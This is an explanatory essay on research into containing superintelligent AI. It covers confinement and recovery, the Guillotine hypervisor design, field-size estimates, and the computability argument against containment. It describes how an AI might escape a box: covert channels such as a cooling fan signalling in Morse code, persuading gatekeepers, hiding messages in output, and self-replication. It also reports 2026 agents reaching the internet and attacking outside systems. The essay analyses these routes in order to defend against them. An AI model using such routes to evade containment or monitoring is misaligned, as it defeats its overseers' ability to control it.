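# Why Few Organisations Research the Containment of Superintelligent AI

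## What does it mean to contain a superintelligent AI?

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence from affecting the world without the permission of the people responsible for it. It includes controls on the computers that run the AI and on the channels through which it can send anything out. It also includes what governments, companies and network operators might do to stop an AI that is already running on somebody else's computers. The subject grew out of a computer-security problem that dates from 1973, and it has stayed small. Few organisations work on containing a very capable AI, while alignment (research on making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave) have institutes, grant programmes and company teams.

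In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly everything, with social skills and wisdom counted as well as scientific creativity. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify and does not need to be contained, because its ability is limited to chess. A superintelligence would be difficult to contain because its abilities would be so broad. They would include computer security, so it would probably understand its containment system better than the engineers who built it, and its social skills could help it persuade the people guarding it. Nobody has shown that such an AI exists yet, so claims about containing one rest on argument and on extrapolation from weaker systems.

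### Confinement and containment

Writers use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" loosely. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) say in a footnote to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that they use all three to mean the same thing. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had earlier written of a "confinement problem" in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which proposed a more secure environment that might delay harm from an AI. His article for the Institute of Art and Ideas is titled *The AI containment problem*, but its first section heading uses "confinement". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses "containment" much more broadly, to mean complete control, with every action predictable and every safety requirement met.

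Barrett and Baum (2016) use clearer terms in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They define an AI system as the software and the hardware it runs on, including any cameras, monitors or robot arms. *Confinement* is any restriction that designers build into that system. Their example is a metal box that blocks the computer's radio emissions. Somebody has to buy and install the box, but it counts as confinement because it has almost no effect on the rest of the world. Code that stops the AI from moving objects also counts. *Containment* includes confinement as well as measures in the rest of the world, such as using other AIs to restrain this one, which Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement.

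Their definition of failure is very narrow, though. Containment fails only when the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. If an AI copied itself onto a rented server and its operators deleted the copy a day later, containment would have held by this definition. But the AI would have escaped in the ordinary sense, and an engineer would need to know about the escape to improve the containment. A more useful definition is that containment fails once the AI affects the world in a way that nobody allowed, with the severity of the failure treated as a separate question.

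The distinction between confinement and containment matters because people draw conclusions about one from evidence about the other. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that powerful AI systems are "uncontainable" from the claim that boxing is unlikely to succeed. This follows only if nobody outside the box could contain them either. That may be true, but it depends on networks, companies and states, so an analysis of boxes cannot establish it. Barrett and Baum leave the same gap. They define the wider term but say in a footnote that they do not model the other measures society might take.

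### Holding an AI, and getting it back

*Hardware confinement* means keeping an AI on specified machines by physical isolation and restricted channels. The best-known measure is the air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Shielding blocks signals that need no cable. Yampolskiy's example in *The AI containment problem* is an AI that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan. Restricted output channels limit the messages that the AI is supposed to send. An AI that can only answer yes or no can do less through its output than one that writes programs. Often a *gatekeeper*, a person who receives the output, decides whether the AI gets more access, so containment also depends on that person's judgement.

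Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap alone does not protect the tests that researchers run on the AI, the monitoring systems or the hardware, all of which the AI could tamper with from the inside. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's point that an AI sealed off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real problem. Anyone who builds a superintelligence in order to use it will therefore leave some channel to the outside world open, and the practical question is how narrow that channel can be before the AI stops being worth its cost.

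If confinement fails, *post-escape recovery* consists of finding the machines on which the AI runs, stopping it, removing every copy and repairing the damage. Most of those machines would belong to people who never agreed to run the AI. The laboratory that built it may know it best but have no authority over any of them. An escape becomes a *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, only if recovery fails or nobody attempts it.

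Humans may be unable to carry out such a recovery against a superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *option control* considers it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only another superintelligent AI could stop a superintelligent AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If this is right, the outcome depends on AI enforcement, and recovery plans that rely on people alone would fail.

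### The confinement problem of 1973

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. The service can injure the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program, and he set that problem aside. He had some hope of preventing leaks, and he called that task the confinement problem. AI safety research today is divided in much the same way between alignment researchers, who work on whether the program does what it should, and containment researchers, who work on what it could do to the world if it does not.

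Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel that carries them:

- Storage, such as a file that the service writes and another program reads later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill. The owner must receive a bill, and the exact amount on it can encode data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Total isolation, under which the service may call no other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and that a trusted supervisor program enforce this. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate. These measures require a list of the channels, and he doubted that there is a rigorous way to find every channel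 in a system of even moderate complexity. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* applies the idea to AI, defining a machine as contained if neither its process of computing nor its answers leak classified information.

Something changes when the program inside is intelligent. Lampson's service has no particular reason to prefer one fragment of the data over another, so a cap on the number of leaked bits is also a rough cap on the damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this inference breaks down for agents that reason about what to send. Such an agent can spend its few bits on whichever fact does the most harm. Write $C$ for the capacity left in the channel and $H$ for the entropy of the most harmful fact, that is, the average number of bits needed to convey it. Against an agent of this kind, which shares enough background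 knowledge with its partner, the cap protects the customer only if

$$C < H$$

and for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis, $H$ is at most one bit. The argument assumes a receiver outside who understands the signal, so it applies most directly to AIs that cooperate with one another. A lone AI in a box would first have to find a receiver, perhaps among its guards.

### Limiting abilities or shaping goals

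Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which influences what it wants to do. Most later writers use this division. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists boxing as a method of capability control, along with incentives (an environment in which cooperating benefits the AI), stunting (limiting the AI's abilities or its information) and tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown). The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* includes specifying goals directly and enhancing a system whose motives are already acceptable. Motivation selection corresponds roughly to what people now call alignment.

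Hardware confinement counts as boxing in this scheme. Recovery has no obvious place in it, since none of the listed methods is a plan for getting an escaped AI back. According to a summary published by the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Bostrom held that people must put either kind of method in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. The essay *option control* offers a broader division, in which an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and people can work on both. Preparing the world's networks for an escape would count as work on the environment.

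How much containment adds to alignment depends on how their failures combine. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures must coincide for an accident to happen. In their tree a catastrophe requires both that containment fails and that the AI's goals are unsafe, among other conditions. They assign no probabilities, but the structure implies

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(\text{unsafe goals}) \times P(\text{containment fails} \mid \text{unsafe goals})$$

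The condition in the last term matters because an AI with unsafe goals may have reasons to resist containment that a well-behaved one lacks. The record of well-behaved models is therefore weak evidence about that term. The formula also shows why someone confident in alignment would spend little on containment, because if the first factor is close to zero, the second hardly matters. Babcock and colleagues agree that an AI that had learned human values and helped its makers correct its faults would need no container, but they write that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try.

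### One laboratory, several fields

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that outperforms its whole staff at most intellectual work, and runs it in one locked hall. Researchers from different fields would ask different questions about it.

| Field | What its researchers would ask |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the model pursue the goals we intended, and will it still do so in situations we never tried? |
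| Evaluations | What can the model do, and how does it behave in our tests? |
| AI control | If the model is working against us, what useful work can we still get from it under monitoring and restrictions? |
| Sandboxing | Can the program that is running now damage the computer around it? |
| Weight security | Can a thief copy the model? |
| Hardware confinement | Can the model get anything out of this hall that we did not approve, if it looks for a way? |
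| Post-escape recovery | The model runs on machines we do not own. Who can find it and stop it? |

Evaluations depend on confinement more than the table suggests. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that once an AI reaches human level or beyond, testing it may be unsafe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks.) Evaluators need to confine the model before they begin, because a test for dangerous abilities measures the model without restraining it. Their results show what the model did while confined.

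AI control is the field closest to containment and the easiest to confuse with it. Its researchers also assume that the model may be hostile. But they mostly have models near human level in mind, and they want the model to stay useful, whereas a containment researcher could accept a box that makes it nearly useless. Both fields take many of their tools from sandboxing, the practice of running a program in an isolated computing environment. Engineers developed sandboxing mainly to guard against software written by people. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product that Babcock and colleagues checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

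Weight security means protecting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft by outsiders. A limit on how much data can leave the data centre hinders both a thief and a model trying to escape, so some spending on security also helps with confinement. But a company can rely on its own staff and software to stop thieves, while confinement has to allow for a model that deceives the staff and alters the software.

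### Today's agents and a superintelligence

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) ranks systems by their "escape potential". Level 0 is conventional software, which has none. At level 1, a system may accidentally find behaviour that technically meets its goal but that nobody wanted. At level 2, an agent deliberately tries to hack its environment. Level 3 is for an AGI with the ability and the drive to get through most security measures. The paper said that existing AI either did not try to escape or could not break out of simulations. That was reasonable in 2021, but in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet and attacked outside systems.

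A box that one of those agents can escape will not hold a superintelligence. But a superintelligence may still escape a box that holds every present-day agent, because that box has been tested only against weaker opponents. Babcock and colleagues thought that defenders could probably find and fix the flaws that a human could find, though they saw no reason to expect the repaired box to withstand something smarter than a human.

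After an incident with a current agent, engineers can study what happened, fix the vulnerability and start again, and security generally improves this way, but many of the scenarios that worry Babcock and colleagues allow no second attempt. Better AI for defenders would help, though perhaps not enough. Schroeder de Witt argues that more capable AI mainly helps defenders monitor agents and narrow their channels, while it gives the confined agents more ways to cause harm through whatever channels remain. His argument concerns agents that coordinate, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a single contained superintelligence.

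Yampolskiy attributes some of the confusion about AI control in general to a failure to distinguish between versions of the problem, which differ for narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and AI that improves itself. Progress on one version may not be progress on the next. Without these distinctions, a count of the organisations that study the containment of superintelligence would include every company that runs its AI agents in a sandbox.

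## Which organisations study containment, and how small is the effort?

No research organisation appears to focus mainly on containing superintelligence. A few academics write about confinement, and a few policy institutes write about what governments should do once an AI is out of control, but most of them also work on other things. The count depends on how containment is defined, ranging from no dedicated organisations under a strict definition to eighteen organisations under a loose one.

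### Academic work on confinement

Three computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton produced the most detailed recent design. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a new kind of hypervisor for running AI models that could endanger humanity. A hypervisor is a program that lets several virtual machines share one physical computer and keeps them apart. Cloud companies use hypervisors to stop one customer from reading another's data. Guillotine is designed for a greater threat, an AI model that studies the system containing it in order to escape.

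The design by Mickens and colleagues starts with the chip, where the model and the hypervisor would run on separate processor cores, with no wiring from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. On an ordinary processor they would share circuits, and the hypervisor's work would leave traces in shared caches that the model may be able to detect. The hypervisor could pause the model, read or change its memory, and cut its power. It would also prevent the model from adding new executable code while running, which would remove one way for the model to improve itself.

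Guillotine would route every input and output through a layer of software on the hypervisor's cores. This software should be simple enough for engineers to prove that it is free of certain bugs, and it would take the model offline if it failed one of its own checks. Guillotine would identify itself to every computer it connects to, so that the other side can treat the connection with suspicion. It would also refuse to connect to another Guillotine system, in case two confined models tried to improve each other.

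If the chip and the software both fail, the design falls back on switches that disconnect the network cables and, as a last resort, on flooding the data centre. Important decisions would need a vote among several administrators. Inspectors would check the hardware regularly, because a model might persuade a technician to alter it or add more hardware. The design also includes laws, because the hypervisor only helps if developers have to use it.

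Guillotine does much to close what Lampson called covert channels, but in normal operation the model can still receive any input and send any output, under monitoring. Further restrictions depend on a misbehaviour detector or on the administrators. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and include it among the design's trusted components. The candidates they sketch come mostly from research on language models. Containing a superintelligence would depend heavily on the detector, because an AI that could hide a harmful plan in useful advice would not need to break the chip.

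*Guillotine* is also only a workshop paper, and it calls for processors with features that ordinary ones lack. Its introduction ends with the hope that researchers who build computer systems will become more involved in discussions of existential risk from AI. This suggests that few of the people best qualified to work on hardware confinement were involved in the subject in 2025.

The count includes two other academics. Yampolskiy has written about confinement since 2011, and Schroeder de Witt, at the University of Oxford, released a note on strategic confinement in 2026. The papers by Babcock and colleagues and by Barrett and Baum are about ten years old.

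### Policy work on recovery

Work on recovery comes mostly from policy institutes, usually under the name "loss of control". RAND, an American policy institute with a European branch, RAND Europe, published at least two reports in 2025. The 61-page *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and developers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on crisis exercises built around a "Robot Insurgency" scenario.

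The Transformative Futures Institute has one author who writes on containment. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control is impossible from cases in which it is extremely costly. He proposes an active response only for the costly cases, and recommends investing in resilience beforehand for the impossible ones. The active response is therefore meant for AIs that people can still defeat, which may not include a superintelligence.

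Apollo Research is best known for testing whether AI models deceive their developers. Four of its staff wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers on preparing for future threats of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has worked on warning signs. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a severity scale. Levels 2 to 4 describe accumulating evidence from research and from deployed models. At level 5, control has failed at its foundations, corrective measures do not work, and there are "limited containment options". Recovery research would have to begin at roughly this level. IST's *Q&A* about the report names three co-authors.

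Nineteen people wrote these five publications, and the academics bring the total to twenty-four. This count gives only a rough idea of scale, since someone may have spent two weeks or a whole year on a report, and it leaves out assistants and reviewers. None of these institutions appears to maintain a permanent team for recovering an escaped AI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a borderline case. It has argued for a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would help with recovery because people need to know about an escape before they can respond to it. The proposal seems too indirect to count as recovery research, since the system would also collect reports of biased software and faulty medical tools.

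The AI Containment Research Group at Birkbeck, University of London, studies ethical and social questions, despite its name. Its research areas include open-source AI, threats to democracy, regulation, and whether human involvement improves automated decisions. It also plans to audit the EU's AI Act "from the containment perspective". The group appears to use "containment" to mean society's control over a technology, as does Mustafa Suleyman, whom it cites on another point. In late 2024, its page listed its projects and funding as "to be confirmed".

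The table below gives the whole inventory. Its last two rows cover neighbouring fields, and narrow and broad counts differ mainly in whether they include these fields.

| Organisation | What it studies | Which AI it has in mind | Known staff or output | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Princeton | Hardware confinement | AGI at or above human level | Mickens and colleagues: three authors, one workshop paper | Paper from 2025, no sequel known |
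| University of Louisville | Confinement, mainly its limits | Superintelligence | Yampolskiy, several papers since 2011 | Yes, mostly on AI control in general |
| University of Oxford | Confinement of cooperating agents | Agents that reason strategically | Schroeder de Witt, one note | Yes, 2026 |
| RAND | Recovery and preparedness | Advanced AI, including AGI | Two reports, eleven authors | Reports from 2025 |
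| Transformative Futures Institute | Recovery | AIs that people can still stop | Gruetzemacher, one report | Yes, May 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Preparedness | Future advanced AI | Stix and colleagues: four authors, one report | Yes, mainly on evaluations |
| IST | Warning signs of loss of control | Mostly present models | Three authors, one report | Yes, as a think tank |
| Birkbeck | Neither, despite the name | AI in general | No confirmed projects in late 2024 | Unclear |
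| AI control groups | Monitoring and restrictions | Mostly near human level | 5 to 50 staff across the field | Yes |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI groups | Partly confinement, by letting only proven-safe actions through | Worst-case AI | 10 to 100 staff across the field | Yes |

### How this compares with the rest of AI safety

The staff figures in the last two rows come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. Arb Research is a research consultancy. Its reviewers sorted a year of technical work into research agendas and estimated how many full-time people were working on many of them. They warn that they are not specialists in most of these subjects and that they spent only about two hours on each entry. Here are some of their estimates, from the largest to the smallest:

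| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behaviour through its outputs) | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering (working out what happens inside a model) | 100 to 200 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | More than 100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning) | 10 to 100 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI (proofs that an AI's outputs meet a specification) | 10 to 100 |
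| Capability removal (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) | 10 to 50 |
| AI control | 5 to 50 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (predicting how powerful AIs will behave) | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |

Containment has no row because Arb does not list it as an agenda. The closest match is a branch of Guaranteed-Safe AI called "secure containers", in which a program stands between people and a dangerous AI and lets through only the actions it can prove safe. This is a form of confinement, and it targets the worst case. But it is only one of the two routes Arb gives for Guaranteed-Safe AI, so an unknown fraction of that agenda's 10 to 100 people work on it.

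Boxing does appear in the review as a problem. For each agenda, Arb's reviewers guessed which problems it would help solve, using an existing list of alignment problems. One of these is that a boxed AGI might escape by hiding messages in its output or by deceiving a particular person. The reviewers matched at least five agendas to this problem, including safeguards, capability removal and chain-of-thought monitoring. So people working on other things might make boxes safer, although no agenda is about boxing itself.

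Evaluations are at the other extreme. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* page describes them as "so massive" that they needed a top-level section. The review's *Evals* page divides this section into twelve kinds of test, with paper counts that add up to 183, though a paper can appear more than once in the review. Three of those papers are on self-replication tests, which check whether an AI agent can obtain its own weights, find computing power and copy itself. Containment researchers would learn something from such tests about the abilities of the AI they are trying to contain.

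Containment looks less unusual beside the small agendas in the table than it does beside evaluations. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, and Arb gives ranges of 1 to 10 people for several other theoretical subjects. Twenty-four authors working part-time on containment might amount to a similar effort. Containment differs from these agendas more in organisation than in size. The small theoretical agendas have names, reading lists and recognised leaders, and a student who wanted to join one would know whom to contact. The authors who work on containment are spread over computer systems, philosophy and emergency planning, and they don't form an agenda that Arb's reviewers could list.

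Arb lists the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and none has containment in its name. Google DeepMind has a team called Loss of Control, but Arb describes its work as control and alignment evaluations. Anthropic has a control team. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each company.

### How much does a missing entry prove?

The absence of a containment agenda from Arb's review is good evidence about published technical research but weak evidence about everything else, because the reviewers left out many of the places where they might have found containment. They say that they ignore policy, resilience, automated cybersecurity and "SL4 datacentres", which are data centres hardened against very capable attackers. Resilience and policy would include most work on recovery, and a hardened data centre is about the nearest thing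 to hardware confinement that a company might build.

According to *Methodology*, the team searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They added everything by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, other people's lists of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model first filtered these, and the team sorted the rest by hand into about 70 agendas. About 800 links remained, compared with about 300 the year before, partly because the field had grown and partly because the team had looked harder.

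The keyword search would have missed *Guillotine*, the most detailed recent paper on hardware confinement. Its abstract describes sandboxes, rogue AIs and existential threats to humanity, but contains none of the three search phrases, so the reviewers could have found it only by another route. The search would also miss any other paper by systems researchers who do not use the vocabulary of AI safety. *Methodology* warns more generally that a paper's omission is not strong evidence about its relevance. Arb Research also acknowledges that the review mostly captures problems on which people can already write a paper, and there is no superintelligence yet on which to run experiments.

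A genealogy of AI safety directions from July 2026 does not name containment as a direction. It does name AI control, which it traces to the founding of Redwood Research in 2021. The genealogy lists 323 sourced events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant or an important paper, and assigns them to 129 actors and 18 directions. A separate search of arXiv found 3,813 distinct AI safety papers for 2025, up from 351 in 2021.

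I find the genealogy's list of new organisations more informative than its list of directions. It has 24 organisations founded in 2024 alone, many of them groups of one to five people with a narrow speciality. The recent ones include several companies that study the insides of models, and one group each for chain-of-thought monitoring, practical AI control, and the risk that AI locks a society into bad values or institutions. People were evidently willing to found organisations for specialised problems, but none of the new groups the genealogy describes was for containment.

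The genealogy doesn't independently confirm Arb's review, though. Its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from that review, so it probably also lacks anything that Arb's reviewers missed. The compiler also warns that the number of events in a direction shows how much they recorded, which may differ from how much happened.

The one map that includes containment is a taxonomy of technical AI safety that a postdoctoral researcher drew up in 2025. It has 27 topics in seven groups, plus a few that the researcher considers less closely related to safety. "Containment & sandboxing" is one of the 27, next to benchmarking, red-teaming and monitoring running systems. The researcher calls the taxonomy a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas. It doesn't count people or papers, so it doesn't show what share of the effort goes to containment.

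The list defines that topic as enforcing least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task, and limiting what autonomous agents can reach outside. This is good practice for the agents companies run now, but the definition doesn't cover isolated hardware, an AI that outthinks its guards, or what to do after an escape. The entry describes the version of containment that least resembles the problem of superintelligence, so a reader who saw "containment" on the list might wrongly conclude that the field has the subject covered.

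### Work filed under other names

The largest unknown is how much unpublished security work AI companies do. Companies have good reason not to describe how they isolate their models, since the description would help thieves, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has fifty engineers working on confinement or none. Most of this security work is probably meant to stop human attackers, so only part of it would count as confinement. Companies may also have changed how much of it they do in response to the incidents of 2026.

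Some relevant work is called AI control, under which Arb lists 22 papers and posts. Most of this work is meant for weaker models, but some of it extends beyond human-level AI, since one of the listed items, by Korbak and colleagues, has "A trajectory from today to superintelligence" in its title. A count of containment research should therefore include some control work, but not all of it.

Cybersecurity is a much larger field. Someone who improves the isolation between virtual machines may be doing more for AI containment than most of the people in the inventory, without having thought about superintelligence. Chip governance, meaning the rules and technical mechanisms that determine who can obtain advanced AI chips and what they can run on them, could also help. If governments knew where all the large clusters of chips were, they would have a list of places to look for an escaped AI. But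 the people who work on chip governance usually have other purposes, such as enforcing export controls.

I think whether to count these cases depends on the question we want to answer, and no single boundary is correct for every question. To judge how well prepared the world is, we should include useful work whatever the intent behind it. Intent matters a great deal if we want to know whether anyone is thinking about superintelligence in particular, because somebody has to check whether a tool built for weaker opponents would still work.

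The size of the field is uncertain too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance. It covers organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. A reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing, and the author agreed to look into those the reader named. Arb's figures for iterative alignment and safeguards alone add up to more than 600, because Arb includes staff at AI companies who adjust commercial models.

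Even so, the comparison is fairly robust at the small end. Suppose that all twenty-four authors worked on containment full-time, which they almost certainly did not. Their share of the field would be

$$\frac{24}{600 + 500} \approx 2\%$$

and if each of them spent three months of a year on it, the share would be about half a per cent. If the field is larger than 1,100 people, both figures fall. Only a substantial amount of unpublished or differently labelled work could raise them much.

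### A narrow count and a broad count

No organisation qualifies for the narrow count, which covers only those whose main purpose is to study how to hold a superintelligence on particular hardware or how to recapture one. If we include any group with a technical design from 2025 or 2026 for confining an AI at or above human level, there is one, the collaboration between Harvard and Princeton. If we also include arguments about whether confinement is possible, Yampolskiy's work at Louisville brings the count to two.

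The broad count includes every organisation with public work on confining an advanced AI, controlling one that may be hostile, or responding to a loss of control. Four are universities (Harvard, Princeton, Louisville and Oxford) and four are policy or evaluation organisations (RAND, the Transformative Futures Institute, Apollo Research and IST). Arb names five more under AI control: Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It names another five under Guaranteed-Safe AI: the British research agency ARIA, LawZero, Atlas Computing, the Future of Life Foundation and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The total is eighteen, but the true number is probably higher because Arb names only some of the organisations working on each agenda.

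Eighteen organisations work on restricting AIs they do not trust, including three of the leading AI companies and a government institute, so it is no longer true that few do. Arb's ranges for the two agendas add up to between 15 and 150 people. Adding the twenty-four authors would bring the upper end to about a sixth of a field of 1,100, which is hardly neglect, but the lower end would still be small. The range is so wide that we cannot tell from the broad count whether containment in this sense gets too little attention.

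Even on the broad count, very few groups publish designs for hardware that could hold an AI more capable than its guards. The ten organisations from the control and Guaranteed-Safe agendas do not obviously change that, since they work mainly on monitoring, restrictions and proofs. Few organisations also study recovery. The four on the list that do are all policy or evaluation organisations, with one or two reports each.

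## Does computability theory show that containment is impossible?

If containment were known to be impossible, that would explain why few organisations research it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can work out. They had released the theorem behind this argument as a preprint in 2016. The theorem is correct and its proof is short, but it concerns one way of containing an AI, in which a program has to predict whether any given AI will do harm, block it if so, and let it run if not.

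### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints a single word and stops, and others run forever. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it.

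The *halting problem* is to write a single program, Halts, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether that program would stop on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that Halts cannot exist. If it did, we could write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Halts returns "stops", and stops if Halts returns "runs forever". If we run Contrary on its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts returns, which contradicts the assumption that Halts is always correct.

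Real computers have finite memory, so a program running on one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a checker could in principle find out which. But a memory of one megabit already has about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that the checker would need a much bigger computer than the one it checks. Checking only a limited number of steps doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker can always settle what a program does in its first $T$ steps, but that any checker which is never wrong must spend essentially all $T$ steps on some programs. Checking a year of an AI's activity could therefore take about as much computing as running the AI for that year.

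### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that receives an input $D$, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They then define a function $\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$, which returns TRUE if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. To show that no program can compute this function for every $R$ and $D$, they use a program with two lines:

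```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is an instruction that harms people and takes a finite time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody has written Harm, and that it always finishes and is never wrong.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$ for which we would like to know whether $T$ halts.
3. Without running HaltHarm, ask Harm whether HaltHarm would hurt anyone when given $T$ and $I$.
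4. If $T$ halts on $I$, HaltHarm would get to its second line, so Harm returns TRUE. If $T$ runs forever, HaltHarm would never get there, so Harm returns FALSE.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. The contradiction arises however Harm works, even if it only reads the AI's code, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that a harm-checker would have to simulate the AI.

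To extend the argument to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues use another function, $\mathrm{Control}(R,D)$, which blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it otherwise. Since Control depends on Harm, they conclude that containment is incomputable. Building Control in some other way would not avoid this, because anyone with a working Control could learn the value of Harm by submitting $R$ and $D$ and seeing whether it blocked the run.

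To connect this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that $R$ can simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and that its language includes HarmHumans. Such an AI could run HaltHarm, but an AI that can run any program won't necessarily run every program. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, replies that people could carry out arbitrary programs by hand but choose what to work on for reasons, and that engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

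The definition of "containable" matters even more than this assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Without that last condition the problem would be trivial, because a strategy that blocked every program would block every harmful one. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting harmful programs from harmless ones, but containment in the ordinary sense, keeping an AI from affecting the world without permission, does not require this.

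### Proving one program safe

CSER gives the example of a toy program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone who reads it can see that it is harmless, even though no method can determine for every program whether it is harmless. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

Some cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. They use busy beavers to illustrate how hard their own problem is. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols before halting as any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever but had not proved to do so. In 2024 an online collaboration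 called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

Yampolskiy, who is otherwise very pessimistic about controlling AI, makes the same reservation. He writes in *On Controllability of AI* that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result, "but only for arbitrary programs". He accepts that designers could in theory build a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but he doesn't expect them to. Some 10,000 people attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to a safety workshop there. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, Yampolskiy gives them at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first AGI, which leaves about a 91 per cent chance that it will be what he calls an arbitrary AI.

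Workshop attendance is a poor guide to what the leading companies will build, but the larger problem is that the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, one checker must work for every possible program. An AI built by people who never thought about safety is still one program, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that program would be to analyse. It would probably be very hard, because engineers train large neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and nobody can currently prove much about what such a network will do. Yampolskiy's practical worry is reasonable because of the state of engineering, not because of the halting problem.

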